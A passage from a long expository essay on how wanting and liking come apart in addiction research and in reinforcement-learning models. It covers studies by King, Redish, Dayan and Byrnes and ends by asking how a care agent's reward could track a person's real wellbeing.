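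*Subjective Responses to Alcohol* (2021) describes how Andrea King's group at the University of Chicago tested this over a decade. The group recruited 190 drinkers aged 21 to 35, excluding anyone who had ever been dependent on alcohol. Some drank heavily and binged every week, while others had one to five drinks a week.

At the start, and again five and ten years later, participants came to the laboratory for two sessions, drinking alcohol in one and a placebo with a slight taste of alcohol in the other. They knew only that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or some combination. Over the next three hours they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much they liked the effect they were feeling and whether they would like more of the drink. The researchers subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings.

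After ten years, 39 of the 184 people still in the study had alcohol use disorder. From the start, this group had liked alcohol more than the others did and had wanted more of it. Over the decade, their wanting increased further relative to the others (p = 0.001). Their liking stayed high, but its further increase was not significant (p = 0.104).

These results support the theory, but liking may also have increased. Its estimated increase was about half the increase in wanting (1.09 against 2.20 in the statistical model). The researchers analysed the two ratings separately and did not report a direct test of whether wanting rose more than liking. The affected group had only 39 people, 20 of them with a mild disorder, so the study could have missed a real increase in liking. The question about wanting more measures conscious wanting, which may differ from incentive salience.

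The study is a bigger problem for the older theory that people with addictions take drugs mainly to relieve withdrawal. On that theory, a drug's pleasant effect sets off an opposing unpleasant reaction that grows with repeated use, so the drug gives less and less pleasure and the user eventually takes it to feel normal. King's group found no such decline in pleasure over ten years.

The group also measured relief directly in *Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect*, a 2025 study in which 221 people answered questions on their phones during an ordinary evening of drinking and an evening without alcohol. The 120 participants with alcohol use disorder averaged 8.5 drinks in three hours, and their stimulation and enjoyment rose and stayed raised for most of that time. The same was true of the 64 who also had a depressive disorder, even though they should have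 been especially likely to drink for relief. Alcohol reduced sadness, stress and anxiety only modestly, in people with and without alcohol use disorder. In an interview for AJP Audio (2025), King says that the drinkers without the disorder liked the effects a little more as they drank but did not want more alcohol.

However, the study recruited only people aged 21 to 35 who had no current desire to stop drinking, and recorded only the first three hours of a drinking session, so it would probably miss someone who drinks in the morning to stop their hands shaking. Relief from withdrawal may matter much more in severe, long-standing alcoholism than it did in this group.

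Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, but doubt that this is the main problem. Cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal is fairly mild, and if relief were the only motive, addiction should end once withdrawal does. They also think withdrawal can increase wanting, since opioid withdrawal reportedly makes drug cues more attractive.

### Compulsions caused by Parkinson's medication

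Alcohol acts on many brain chemicals, so the Chicago study can't show that dopamine caused the increase in wanting. Parkinson's medication provides more specific evidence. Dopamine agonists treat the disease by stimulating dopamine receptors directly, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Robinson and Berridge note that unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have these problems, so the disease itself probably isn't the cause.

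Some patients who take levodopa come to crave it, a condition called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. They take far more than their doctor prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Early reports suggested that these patients craved levodopa only as it wore off, but later studies found that the craving can continue or intensify just after a dose. These patients don't like the medication more than other patients do. In one imaging study, levodopa released more dopamine in those who wanted it more, but the amount released was unrelated to how much they liked it.

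Estimates of how many medicated patients develop strong new urges depend on what researchers count. Robinson and Berridge write that "up to 45%" may develop them. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also reports about 45%, but it counts anyone with at least one of six behaviours, including binge eating (23.2%), excessive devotion to a hobby (14.7%), compulsive medication use (9.4%) and pathological gambling (4.2%). *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports 46.6%, based on a screening questionnaire given to 90 Brazilian patients.

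Larger clinical studies give much lower figures. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6% of a comparison group. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found them in about 11.5% of 470 patients in Luxembourg, with a rate of 15.4% among those who took dopamine agonists and 6.9% among those who did not. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) confirmed them in only 9 of 217 patients (4.15%) in Shanghai, after a specialist interviewed the possible cases. The 45% figure is therefore best treated as an upper estimate that includes milder behaviours. A recognizable disorder probably affects closer to one patient in eight, and a higher share of those on agonists.

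There is good evidence that the drugs contribute. In the Spanish study the risk rose with agonist dose, and in Luxembourg the disorders became more common among agonist users over two years. It is less clear that the drugs work by sensitization, because extra dopamine stimulation can increase wanting while the drug is present without changing the brain permanently. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in current users, which suggests that part of the effect requires the drug to be active.

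The best evidence for sensitization comes from brain scans. When patients with compulsions looked at images related to their compulsion, levodopa released more dopamine in them than in patients without compulsions. But this difference might have existed before treatment. The Spanish patients with compulsions were more likely than the others to have had earlier impulse control problems.

### Rats that return to a shock rod

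If wanting can increase without liking, an animal might want something it doesn't like at all. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, produced something close to this in rats. They made neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, responsive to laser light. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a mild but painful shock. The laser turned on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

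Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning and received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They sniffed and chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier in front of it, the rats climbed over about five times in 15 minutes. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod, making more than three times as many responses for it as for a sound from their home cage.

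The rats flinched at each shock just as the controls did. Amygdala stimulation can relieve pain, so the shocks may still have hurt them less. But the same kind of stimulation made rats more fearful of a tone that predicted an unavoidable foot shock. Warlow and colleagues accept that partial pain relief may have prolonged the chewing in a few rats, but they do not think it caused the attraction.

Two findings count against another explanation, that the laser itself was pleasant enough to make up for the shocks. Only 7 of 29 rats would work for the laser alone, and a nearly identical rod that gave no shock did not become attractive. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that about 60% of rats would work for the laser, which weakens this evidence. But the rats that would not work for it still received about 14 shocks per session, not significantly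 fewer than the roughly 17 received by those that would. Control rats received fewer than two.

In the follow-up, stimulating only the amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors made the rod as attractive as stimulating all types of amygdala neurons did. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors did not. Neither did stimulating neurons that release corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress chemical that Robinson and Berridge think can increase wanting without distress.

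The attraction did not last without the laser. When Nguyen and Berridge switched it off for a day, shocks fell to 22% of their earlier level in rats with general stimulation and below 15% in those with only D1 neurons stimulated. Shocks rose again when they turned it back on. The experiments are good evidence that wanting can occur with little or no liking, but they do not show sensitization, which persists after its cause is gone.

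Warlow and colleagues doubt that the rats wanted the pain. The rats sometimes held a paw back from the rod as though avoiding the shock, but then came too close and got shocked anyway. The rod itself seems to have attracted them, even though touching it hurt.

### Habit and choice

Some researchers think addiction is mainly a matter of habit. Habit explains a lapse that happens when someone isn't paying attention. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described recommending an apple to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking, only for the visitor to point out that Guthrie was smoking. Finishing an apple had become his cue to light up. But habit does not explain an intense urge that the person notices and tries to resist.

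Newer habit theories count an action as a habit if it continues after its goal has lost its value, and link such actions to the dorsolateral striatum. Robinson and Berridge object that intense wanting could also keep an action going, and that the dorsolateral striatum affects motivation as well as routine. In people addicted to cocaine, drug cues trigger dopamine release there, and those with a larger release report stronger craving. Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and their colleagues have added that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality. If that quality is motivational, wanting rather than habit explains the compulsion.

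Users also have to find money and a dealer, often in new circumstances each day, which takes planning. A habit theorist could reply that only the final steps, such as lighting the cigarette, are automatic. That is plausible, and habit and strong wanting may well work together. But the rats returned to the shock rod on the first day, before a habit was established, so this kind of attraction does not require a habit.

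Other theorists argue that people with addictions simply choose to take drugs. Many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and users often cut down temporarily when rewarded for it. Robinson and Berridge accept this evidence and agree that taking drugs is not involuntary. They call addiction a motivational compulsion, an urge that influences choice and that the person can resist at some moments but not at others. They compare it to the desire for food during starvation.

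In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) argue that people can't directly control their dopamine system but may still be able to control how it affects what they do. Similarly, people can't choose what they see, but they can decide how to act on it.

Repeated temptation helps explain how someone with real self-control can still relapse. Suppose a recovering user has a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of resisting 300 in a row is about 5%. Choice theorists could accept this calculation and still call each lapse a choice, so the disagreement is partly about words. But sensitization theory also makes the factual claim that the urges are much stronger than those most people face.

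### Two ways for wanting to grow

Sensitization is not the only explanation for why wanting grows. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish showed that an ordinary reinforcement learner would value a drug more and more if the drug interfered with the learner's prediction error.

Normally the prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes expected. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected it. If the brain treats dopamine as a prediction error, each dose will have the effect of a reward that was better than expected, and no amount of learning can cancel that. Redish represents the extra dopamine by a quantity D and sets it as a minimum for the error:

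error = the larger of (reward + discounted next value − current value + D) and D

Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, nothing follows them, and there is no discounting. D is 0.2 for the drug and 0 for food, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table shows the learned value of the cue that leads to each reward.

| Reward number | Error for food | Value of food cue | Error for drug | Value of drug cue |
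|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

The value of the food cue settles at 1. The value of the drug cue rises by at least 0.1 with every dose, although the drug is no more rewarding on the hundredth dose than on the first. This result depends on the minimum. If D were added to the error instead, the drug cue's value would settle at 1.2, because the drug's reward would then fall short of the prediction by exactly D, and the two would cancel.

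Redish compares learned value to wanting rather than liking, so in his model wanting grows without pleasure growing, and without any sensitization. He did not think that value really increases forever, because the body adapts to drugs. In another version of the model, each dose made all rewards and dopamine surges 1% less effective, which kept value finite. With the numbers in the table, it would level off at a little over 10.

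The model also explains some features of drug use. In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced the number of drug choices, but less steeply than it reduced choices of natural rewards (a slope of −0.8 for drugs and −1.5 for natural rewards). A larger alternative reward made the agent choose the drug less often, much as cocaine users choose less cocaine when offered more money instead. But the alternative had less effect as the agent took more doses, so the model predicts that paying people to abstain would work best early in an addiction.

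In the sensitization account, the brain's response to a cue can increase while the cue's learned value stays the same. For example, if sensitization raised κ, the state factor from the previous section, to 3, a drug cue with a value of 1 would have a pull of 3. Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine experiment showed such an effect, although after a single injection rather than repeated doses.

| Question | Redish's model | Sensitization |
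|---|---|---|
| What increases? | The learned value of whatever leads to the drug | The response to the cue, even if its learned value is unchanged |
| Can wanting rise during abstinence? | No, because it rises only with further doses | Yes, if tolerance had been hiding the sensitization |
| Can experience with one reward affect wanting for another? | Not directly | Yes, if both depend on the sensitized system |
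| If one cue already predicts cocaine, does an added cue gain value? | Yes, with every dose | Little or none, if learning works normally |

Drug craving is often higher after a month without the drug than in the first few days, which fits sensitization better than learning. Experiments with rats also fit sensitization better. Rats that had learned that a cue only sometimes led to food later responded more strongly to amphetamine, although they could not have learned anything about the drug from the food. Rats are also more attracted to a cue that brings a reward half the time than to one that always does, even though its learned value should be only half as high. *Disordered gambling* makes the related objection that Redish's model implies only drugs can produce addiction, because natural rewards and money do not stimulate dopamine artificially.

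Redish's model correctly predicted that cocaine would still release dopamine in experienced rats, in addition to the dopamine released by its cue. But this finding doesn't favor the model over the sensitization account, because sensitization also increases the dopamine response to the drug.

### The cocaine blocking experiment

Blocking, the failure to learn about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward, is a better test. In Redish's model, the error with cocaine can never fall below D. With the numbers above, the second cue would gain 0.1 in value with every dose, however well the first cue predicted the drug. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine.

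Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Earlier training with one cue reduced what the rats learned about a second, as it does with food. This is strong evidence against the idea that cocaine produces an error that learning can never cancel. It is only weak evidence for sensitization, because any theory in which learning about cocaine works normally predicts the same result. It is also compatible with a milder version of Redish's idea, in which cocaine exaggerates the error at first but learning eventually cancels it.

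The minimum error causes another problem when a drug has immediate bad effects. If a shock worth −5 accompanied the first dose in the example above, the ordinary error would be 1 − 5 − 0 + 0.2 = −3.8. The minimum replaces this with +0.2, so the drug cue gains value despite the shock. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that this contradicts experiments in which animals ignored a drug's harmful consequences only after prolonged use.

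The proposed model has several levels of decision, from abstract plans down to simple movements. At the abstract level, an animal quickly learns to avoid a drug that comes with punishment. At the lower levels, a preference for the drug builds up slowly and persists once those levels control behaviour. The model therefore allows for both blocking and early sensitivity to punishment.

*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes addiction more broadly than Redish's original model did. It treats addiction as a failure of the brain's decision-making system that can arise in several ways, so an uncancelled prediction error need not be the only cause. Redish noted in 2004 that his original model could also include sensitization if D grew with repeated use.

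## Which parts of a learning agent correspond to liking and wanting

Redish compared learned value to wanting, but this leaves open what liking corresponds to. A standard reinforcement learner has only a few candidates: the reward, the learned value, the prediction error that corrects it, and some way of choosing actions, often a stored inclination towards each one. Writers who have tried to match these quantities to pleasure and desire disagree. The answer matters because liking shapes everything the agent comes to want if it corresponds to reward, whereas later experience can overrule it if it is only an estimate.

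### Liking as reward

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even simple reinforcement learning programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern, so he considers which of their states might be pleasant. He suggests that a reward triggers liking when it becomes conscious. The prediction error only updates the agent's inclinations to act, and these inclinations may produce wanting even without a new reward.

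His main reason, which Berridge and Robinson also gave, is that dopamine surges at a learned cue, while most of the pleasure comes from consuming the reward. In the earlier example of a tone and food, the food was worth 1 on every trial, but the error at the food fell to 0.125 by the fourth. If liking followed the error, the food would have lost seven-eighths of its pleasure by then. Tomasik adds that an unexpectedly large reward raises both the reward value and the error, which could explain how dopamine came to be associated with pleasure.

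This timing is weak evidence by itself, as Zhu's mice showed. The dopamine-depleted rats are better evidence for Tomasik's view. If dopamine carries the prediction error, destroying it should leave the reward intact, and these rats still showed normal liking reactions to sugar. But they also learned to gape at a sweet taste that had preceded nausea. In a standard learner, experience changes the value of whatever leads to a reward, but not the reward function. Experience can change a rat's liking for the taste itself, so if liking is reward, the reward function must also be able to change with experience.

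People can report how they feel, which allows a more direct test. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pleasant feelings follow the reward, the prediction error, or the difference between the reward and what another choice would have brought. In all three cases, a larger reward should improve people's feelings. If feelings follow the prediction error, expecting a dollar more should lower them as much as receiving a dollar more raises them. If they follow the difference from the other choice, a win on the option not chosen should lower them.

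In one study, 101 people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, won or lost up to five dollars on each choice, and saw what the other image would have brought. Now and then they rated how they felt at that moment. In another study, 191 people played a similar game for two dollars a round and rated how their choice or its outcome had made them feel. The table gives the approximate share of the effect on the ratings that fits each of three factors. The rest fits none of them.

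| What people rated | Reward | Prediction error | Comparison with the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their present mood | 18% | 50% | 24% |
| Their reaction to a choice or outcome | 71% | 4% | 9% |

All three factors contributed in both studies, so people's pleasure does not depend on reward alone. The question about a particular event comes closer to measuring liking, and its answers mostly followed reward, as Tomasik would expect. Answers to the question about mood probably also reflected disappointment and regret. Neither study measured the pleasure of a taste, so they are only a loose check on the rat experiments.

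Parr and colleagues also found that feelings influence learning. In a third study, 421 people chose between images that paid at most five cents, but on half the trials they instead won or lost two dollars, as shown in a box. People felt worse about getting the image's payment when the box showed a win than when it showed a loss, although the payment was worth the same. They later preferred images that had paid more, and also images that had happened to leave them feeling better. A pleasant feeling therefore seems to work as an additional reward. This partly matches Tomasik's proposal, except that the feeling depends on what the person expected.

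### Liking as critic

An actor-critic learner has a critic, which estimates how good a situation is, and an actor, which chooses what to do. The critic's prediction error trains both. Campero's *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists 13 features that researchers have linked to conscious pleasure or pain. In one of them, which Campero takes from Holton and Berridge's work on addiction, liking corresponds to the critic and wanting to the actor.

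Liking and wanting could then separate. The dopamine-depleted rats would have a working critic that still rated sugar as good, but an actor that no longer pursued it. An addicted person would have an actor that pursues the drug harder than the critic's rating justifies.

The details fit less well. A standard critic learns from the prediction error, so a rat without dopamine should be unable to revise its judgement of a new taste, but the rats did revise theirs. A critic also rates a cue highly before any reward arrives, because it predicts future reward. Campero notes that liking often depends on immediate sensation, while wanting comes to reflect the long-run consequences of a choice, which is almost the reverse of the usual division. The actor also stops changing once the critic's predictions are accurate and the error is zero, so something outside the standard algorithm, such as sensitization,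 has to increase wanting if it is to keep growing. The critic of a textbook learner is therefore a poor model of the system that judges, though Holton and Berridge may well be right to distinguish that system from one that pursues.

### Liking as an early estimate

In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), Peter Dayan, who analysed the salt experiment with Berridge, proposes that liking is a first estimate of a food's long-run worth, which the brain can later cancel. An early estimate helps because the gut takes a long time to signal that food was nutritious, and by then the animal has done many other things that could have caused the signal. A sweet taste lets the animal guess immediately. Dayan compares this guess to a loan that the processes behind wanting have to repay.

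The proposal uses a technique called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues devised to speed up reinforcement learning without changing what the agent finally learns. The designer gives the agent a hint about how good each situation is, and adds the change in the hint to the prediction error:

error = reward + (next hint − current hint) + next value − current value

Only changes in the hint affect the error, so a rise in the hint adds to the error and an equal fall later subtracts the same amount. In this example, a taste sets the hint immediately, and the hint returns to zero when the gut's signal arrives. The table shows the errors the first time an animal tries each of three flavours, before it has learned anything.

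| Flavour | Hint from taste | Nutrition | Error at the taste | Error when the gut reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, not nutritious | 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

When Dayan simulated these flavours over many meals, the sweet one with no nutrition became attractive almost at once, but its value then fell to zero. The nutritious one with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended highest. The one whose sweetness matched its nutrition reached its final value quickly and stayed there. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared all three, so these are predictions.

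Some evidence supports the separate parts of the account. In experiments where animals lick one liquid while a tube delivers another to their stomachs, how much they go on to eat seems to depend largely on what reaches the gut. Sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, releases as much dopamine in the ventral striatum as sugar does, as a hint should if the brain adds it to the prediction error. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, but it seems to produce little wanting once it reaches the gut.

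Dayan's account also fits what happens when dopamine is lost, because the brain would compute the hint from taste before dopamine neurons responded to it. He accepts that experience can change the hint, as when nausea makes a taste disgusting. In theory such a change would not alter the value the animal finally learns, but it could stop the animal from trying the food often enough to discover that it was harmless.

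Timing is a problem for this account, because an ideal hint would last until signals arrived from the gut, and the brain would have to remember which food had set it. In Dayan's simulation of a hint that faded early, the learned value rose quickly, dipped between about the 200th and 400th trials, and then recovered. Real animals seem to have trouble with timing too. When they received nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, they often credited the wrong ones. The account also doesn't explain sensitization, in which wanting grows while the long-run worth of the reward stays the same. The opioid coldspot in the accumbens is also hard to explain, since injections there reduced rats' liking for sugar but made them eat far more.

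Tomasik and Dayan disagree about how much liking matters in the long run. An agent that likes sweetness will go on valuing it if liking is reward, but if liking is a hint, sweetness influences the agent only at first and nutrition determines what it eventually wants. The three-flavour experiment would help to decide between these views. Dayan also considers a more radical version, in which the outside world supplies no reward. Evolution would have given animals an internal estimate of something like their expected lifetime, and changes in that estimate would serve as reward. Taste and the gut would both provide estimates, and the gut's would be more reliable.

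### PVLV, a model of the dopamine system

A modeller can start with the brain circuits that control dopamine instead of a textbook algorithm. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues took this approach in 2007 with a model called PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value" and pronounced "Pavlov". *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes a much more detailed version.

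They object to the simple temporal-difference rule's prediction that the error at the cue grows only as the error at the reward shrinks. In the earlier example of the tone and food, the two errors added up to 1 on every trial. But when a cue comes more than about four seconds before the reward, real dopamine neurons learn to fire at the cue and still fire strongly at the reward, even after very long training.

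PVLV therefore has separate systems for the two responses. Suppose a light comes on two seconds before a rat gets food. At first only the food makes the dopamine neurons fire. In the earlier versions of the model, according to *Timing and expectation of reward*, the food signal reaches these neurons directly from the lateral hypothalamus. The burst of firing allows the learned value system, in the amygdala, to associate the light with food and then make the dopamine neurons fire at the light.

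The primary value system works at the time of the reward. The ventral striatum learns to predict when the food will come and inhibits the dopamine neurons at that moment, so the food produces a smaller and smaller burst. If the food doesn't come, the ventral striatum makes the dopamine neurons pause by acting through the lateral habenula, a small structure that can silence them. Both systems learn in proportion to the difference between what happened and what they predicted.

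The separation helps to explain what happens when food comes early. Dopamine neurons fire at the food but don't pause at the time when it usually comes, although the simple rule predicts a pause. In PVLV, the light activates a representation of the coming food in the orbitofrontal cortex, and the food's arrival clears it. After that the brain no longer expects food, so the neurons don't pause.

Each system also keeps evidence for and against an outcome separately. When the light stops leading to food, evidence against food builds up, but the original association remains. The new evidence depends on the place where the rat acquired it. This is why an animal relearns a response faster than it first learned it, and why a single unexpected reward can restore almost all of the response.

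Timing is PVLV's weak point. *Timing and expectation of reward* criticizes the earlier versions for not explaining how the brain adjusts to different delays between cue and reward. Mollick and colleagues give the orbitofrontal cortex a role in this, but instead of simulating how it holds the expectation, they give the program information about the coming reward as an input. PVLV therefore does more to explain how the brain could use a sense of timing than how it acquires one.

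Bodily needs can affect the PVLV model only indirectly. The code documentation, pkg.go.dev's *PVLV* (2024), lists four kinds of input: things with inherent value (such as food, water, mating, electric shock and nausea), neutral cues (such as lights and bells), the context, and the timing of expected outcomes. Hunger and thirst have no input of their own. A modeller could simulate hunger by strengthening the food signal, but the model would not do this by itself. Because the model has separate units for each outcome, it could apply a need for water to water cues without changing its response to food cues. But it processes good and bad outcomes through separate pathways, and none of the listed inputs would turn salt from a bad outcome into a good one overnight.

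PVLV has no obvious counterpart of liking. The closest is the signal that food sends to the dopamine neurons. This signal is innate and responds to the reward before dopamine does, so it could survive the loss of dopamine, as liking does. But its role in the model is to trigger dopamine and train the other parts. The hedonic hotspots have no counterpart, and Mollick and colleagues do not include the ventral pallidum among the brain areas they model. A model of dopamine doesn't need these things, but this means an engineer could copy the brain's dopamine system in considerable detail and get an agent that pursues cues and rewards, with nothing in it that clearly corresponds to pleasure.

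*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) offers a related version of the model that is closer to conscious wanting. It reinterprets learned value as the estimated probability of achieving a specific goal. Such an agent would represent its goal as well as how attractive a cue was. But its estimate of success would be no closer to pleasure than ordinary learned value is.

### Byrnes's model of valence and hedonic tone

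Byrnes developed his ideas about the brain partly by studying PVLV. In his *supplement to dopamine post*, he calls the 2020 PVLV paper a "tour de force" and explains where his thinking differs. His later model includes less detail about the anatomy of dopamine, but it has a separate signal for pleasure.

Byrnes's model has two learned parts and an innate one. The thought generator, mainly in the cortex, proposes thoughts and learns a model of the world by predicting what the senses will detect next. Byrnes uses "thought" broadly, to include whatever a person is seeing, remembering or planning. The thought assessors, of which there may be hundreds, learn to predict what each thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste, salivation or pain. One of them supplies the learned value. The innate steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these predictions with signals from the body,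 decides what to do with each thought, and corrects the assessors when they are wrong.

The steering system's most important output is valence, which Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes as the signal that determines whether the brain keeps or drops a thought. If a thought with positive valence is a plan to move, the movement is likely to follow. The brain replaces a thought that has negative valence with another, chosen partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while on a good course and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction.

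He considers incentive salience almost the same thing. A piece of cheese has incentive salience if paying attention to it produces positive valence. But valence belongs to a thought, not to an object or action. For example, someone may feel drawn to the gym when thinking of a New Year's resolution but put off when thinking of its noise and smell.

Hedonic tone is Byrnes's name for the innate signal of pleasure or displeasure, and it corresponds roughly to liking. Valence is a weighted average of this signal and learned value:

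valence = w × hedonic tone + (1 − w) × learned value

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. It is near 1 when the body has clear information, as when a thirsty person feels water on the tongue, and near 0 when the innate circuits have little information, as when someone is working on a math problem.

Byrnes's example of wanting without liking is a cold person who goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The climb is slightly unpleasant, so suppose that hedonic tone is −1. The thought of getting the sweater has a learned value of +3, because warm clothes have helped before. If w is 0.3, then

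valence = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 3 = −0.3 + 2.1 = +1.8

The thought persists and the person keeps climbing. With these numbers, the person would give up only if w rose above 0.75. A massage is the opposite case. Someone enjoying one may have no plan at all, but the positive hedonic tone gives positive valence to the thought of staying, so the person remains on the table.

Hedonic tone also trains learned value. In Byrnes's circuit, the assessor adjusts learned value towards the valence the brain has just computed. Suppose the sweater isn't upstairs, the person keeps looking with the same thought in mind, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first error is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, so learned value falls by 0.6 to 2.4 and valence falls to 1.38. After seven such corrections, valence is just below zero and the person abandons the search. If nothing else changed, learned value would eventually reach −1, the same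 as hedonic tone. In this model, wanting can exceed liking for a while, but experience gradually reduces the difference.

Byrnes argues that an innate circuit can respond to thoughts as well as to events. This is his reply to the many readers who object that their greatest pleasures, such as friendship or discovery, can't come from innate circuits. Realizing, while lying in bed, that someone admires you could trigger such a circuit much as food does when you are hungry. When one reader asked how a fixed circuit could recognize an email from a close friend, Byrnes answered that the learned assessors can recognize it and the circuit receives their output. He adds that not every innate drive is possible, because the genome must have some way to wire it up.

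Some evidence suggests that thoughts alone can change value. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, participants imagined encounters with people they knew, and afterwards gave higher liking ratings to those they had imagined in rewarding encounters (p < 0.001). Their ratings of people in less rewarding encounters did not change significantly. This supports the idea that an imagined event can train learned value, but it doesn't show whether the training signal came from an innate circuit. Liking ratings of people also differ from the immediate pleasure that hedonic tone represents.

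The model fits the separation of wanting and liking in rats if dopamine carries valence and the corrections to the assessors but not hedonic tone. It also fits the salt experiment better than a learner with a single stored value does. When the lever appeared, an assessor could have predicted a salty taste, and the steering system, which monitors the body's sodium, could then have approved of approaching it. Byrnes thinks that in rodents these specific predictions influence behaviour only for a few seconds before the outcome, and that longer plans rely only on learned value. This would explain why some rats short of sodium approached a salt cue at once, while others did not work harder for salt until they had tasted it. Researchers could test this by varying the delay between the action and the salt.

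The cocaine users who preferred a dose they could not feel are harder to explain. If only hedonic tone trains learned value, a drug that produces no pleasure should not become attractive. The drug may have altered the training signal directly, as in Redish's model, or hedonic tone may act without awareness.

Byrnes is unsure about this part of the model. He spent less time on hedonic tone than on valence, showed the account to fewer people, and estimated a roughly 30% chance that he would find it wrong in an important way within a year or two. He has since clarified it, most recently in April 2026, but has not withdrawn it.

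### How a thought gains value

Byrnes uses the term "credit assignment" for the process by which the assessors attach a pleasure to a thought. His first approximation is that the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the pleasure occurs. Someone who bites into an unfamiliar cake and finds it delicious is thinking about eating that cake, so the idea of eating it gains value, and the person feels drawn to it the next time it comes up. Thoughts that lead to getting the cake, such as a plan to visit the bakery, gain more valence than idle daydreams about it, so the person tends to move from daydreaming to planning to buying.

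The rule can easily go wrong. A person who wins a prize may credit hard work or a lucky pair of underwear, depending on which they are thinking about. The process is automatic, so people can't simply decide what to find attractive, but they can influence it indirectly by choosing what to think about.

What the assessors learn depends on when they update. Suppose someone is walking down the street, thinking about a television programme, when a stranger punches them in the back. If the assessors updated at once, the person would come to dread the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain usually avoids this by turning attention to the pain before it assigns credit. Nausea requires a longer delay because bad food takes hours to cause it. Neurons that represent tastes stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, so the brain can still link the illness to an earlier meal.

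Built-in biases also limit which cues can get credit for an outcome. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to link sounds with nausea or tastes with shocks. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea receives information about tastes but little about sounds. A designer could similarly make some associations easier for a machine to learn than others by choosing what information each assessor receives.

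The first thought that predicts the pleasure well also tends to keep the credit for it, as in blocking. A later thought that predicts the pleasure equally well gains no credit, and only a better predictor can displace the first.

Merely learning facts seems to have little effect on what a person wants. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would produce intense feelings but is nearly indifferent to the thought of taking it. People become addicted after using cocaine, not after reading about it. The study of imagined encounters suggests an exception, since vivid imagination changed people's preferences without any real reward. An agent that could imagine in great detail might therefore change its own values more than Byrnes's example suggests.

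### Craving without enjoyment

An agent built on Byrnes's model could crave something without enjoying it, and so pursue something whose hedonic tone was zero or negative. This would normally be temporary, as in the search for the sweater. It could last if something kept experience from correcting learned value, such as an input that acted directly on the error, as drugs do in Redish's model. It could also last if the agent's response to cues grew stronger while learned value stayed the same, as in sensitization. A designer could cause either problem by mistake. An agent built on PVLV is harder to judge, because it could pursue rewards without any part that clearly corresponds to enjoyment. Whether either agent would feel anything is a separate question. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes felt pleasure and displeasure from "functional valence", meaning states that play the same role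 but may not involve any experience. It describes a common view that functional valence is necessary but not sufficient for sentience. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson's remark that "wanting without liking is hell", but that could be true only of an agent that felt its own wanting.

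## When the agent would pursue the intended outcome

Suppose engineers build an agent to help Tom, who lives alone after a stroke. They want it to care how Tom is doing, so they reward it each evening if he says he had a good day. For the agent to care about Tom himself, the reward function has to score how he is really doing, and the agent needs a concept of that. Credit assignment has to attach value to that concept and not to something that usually accompanies it. The agent then has to keep that value in situations that training never included.

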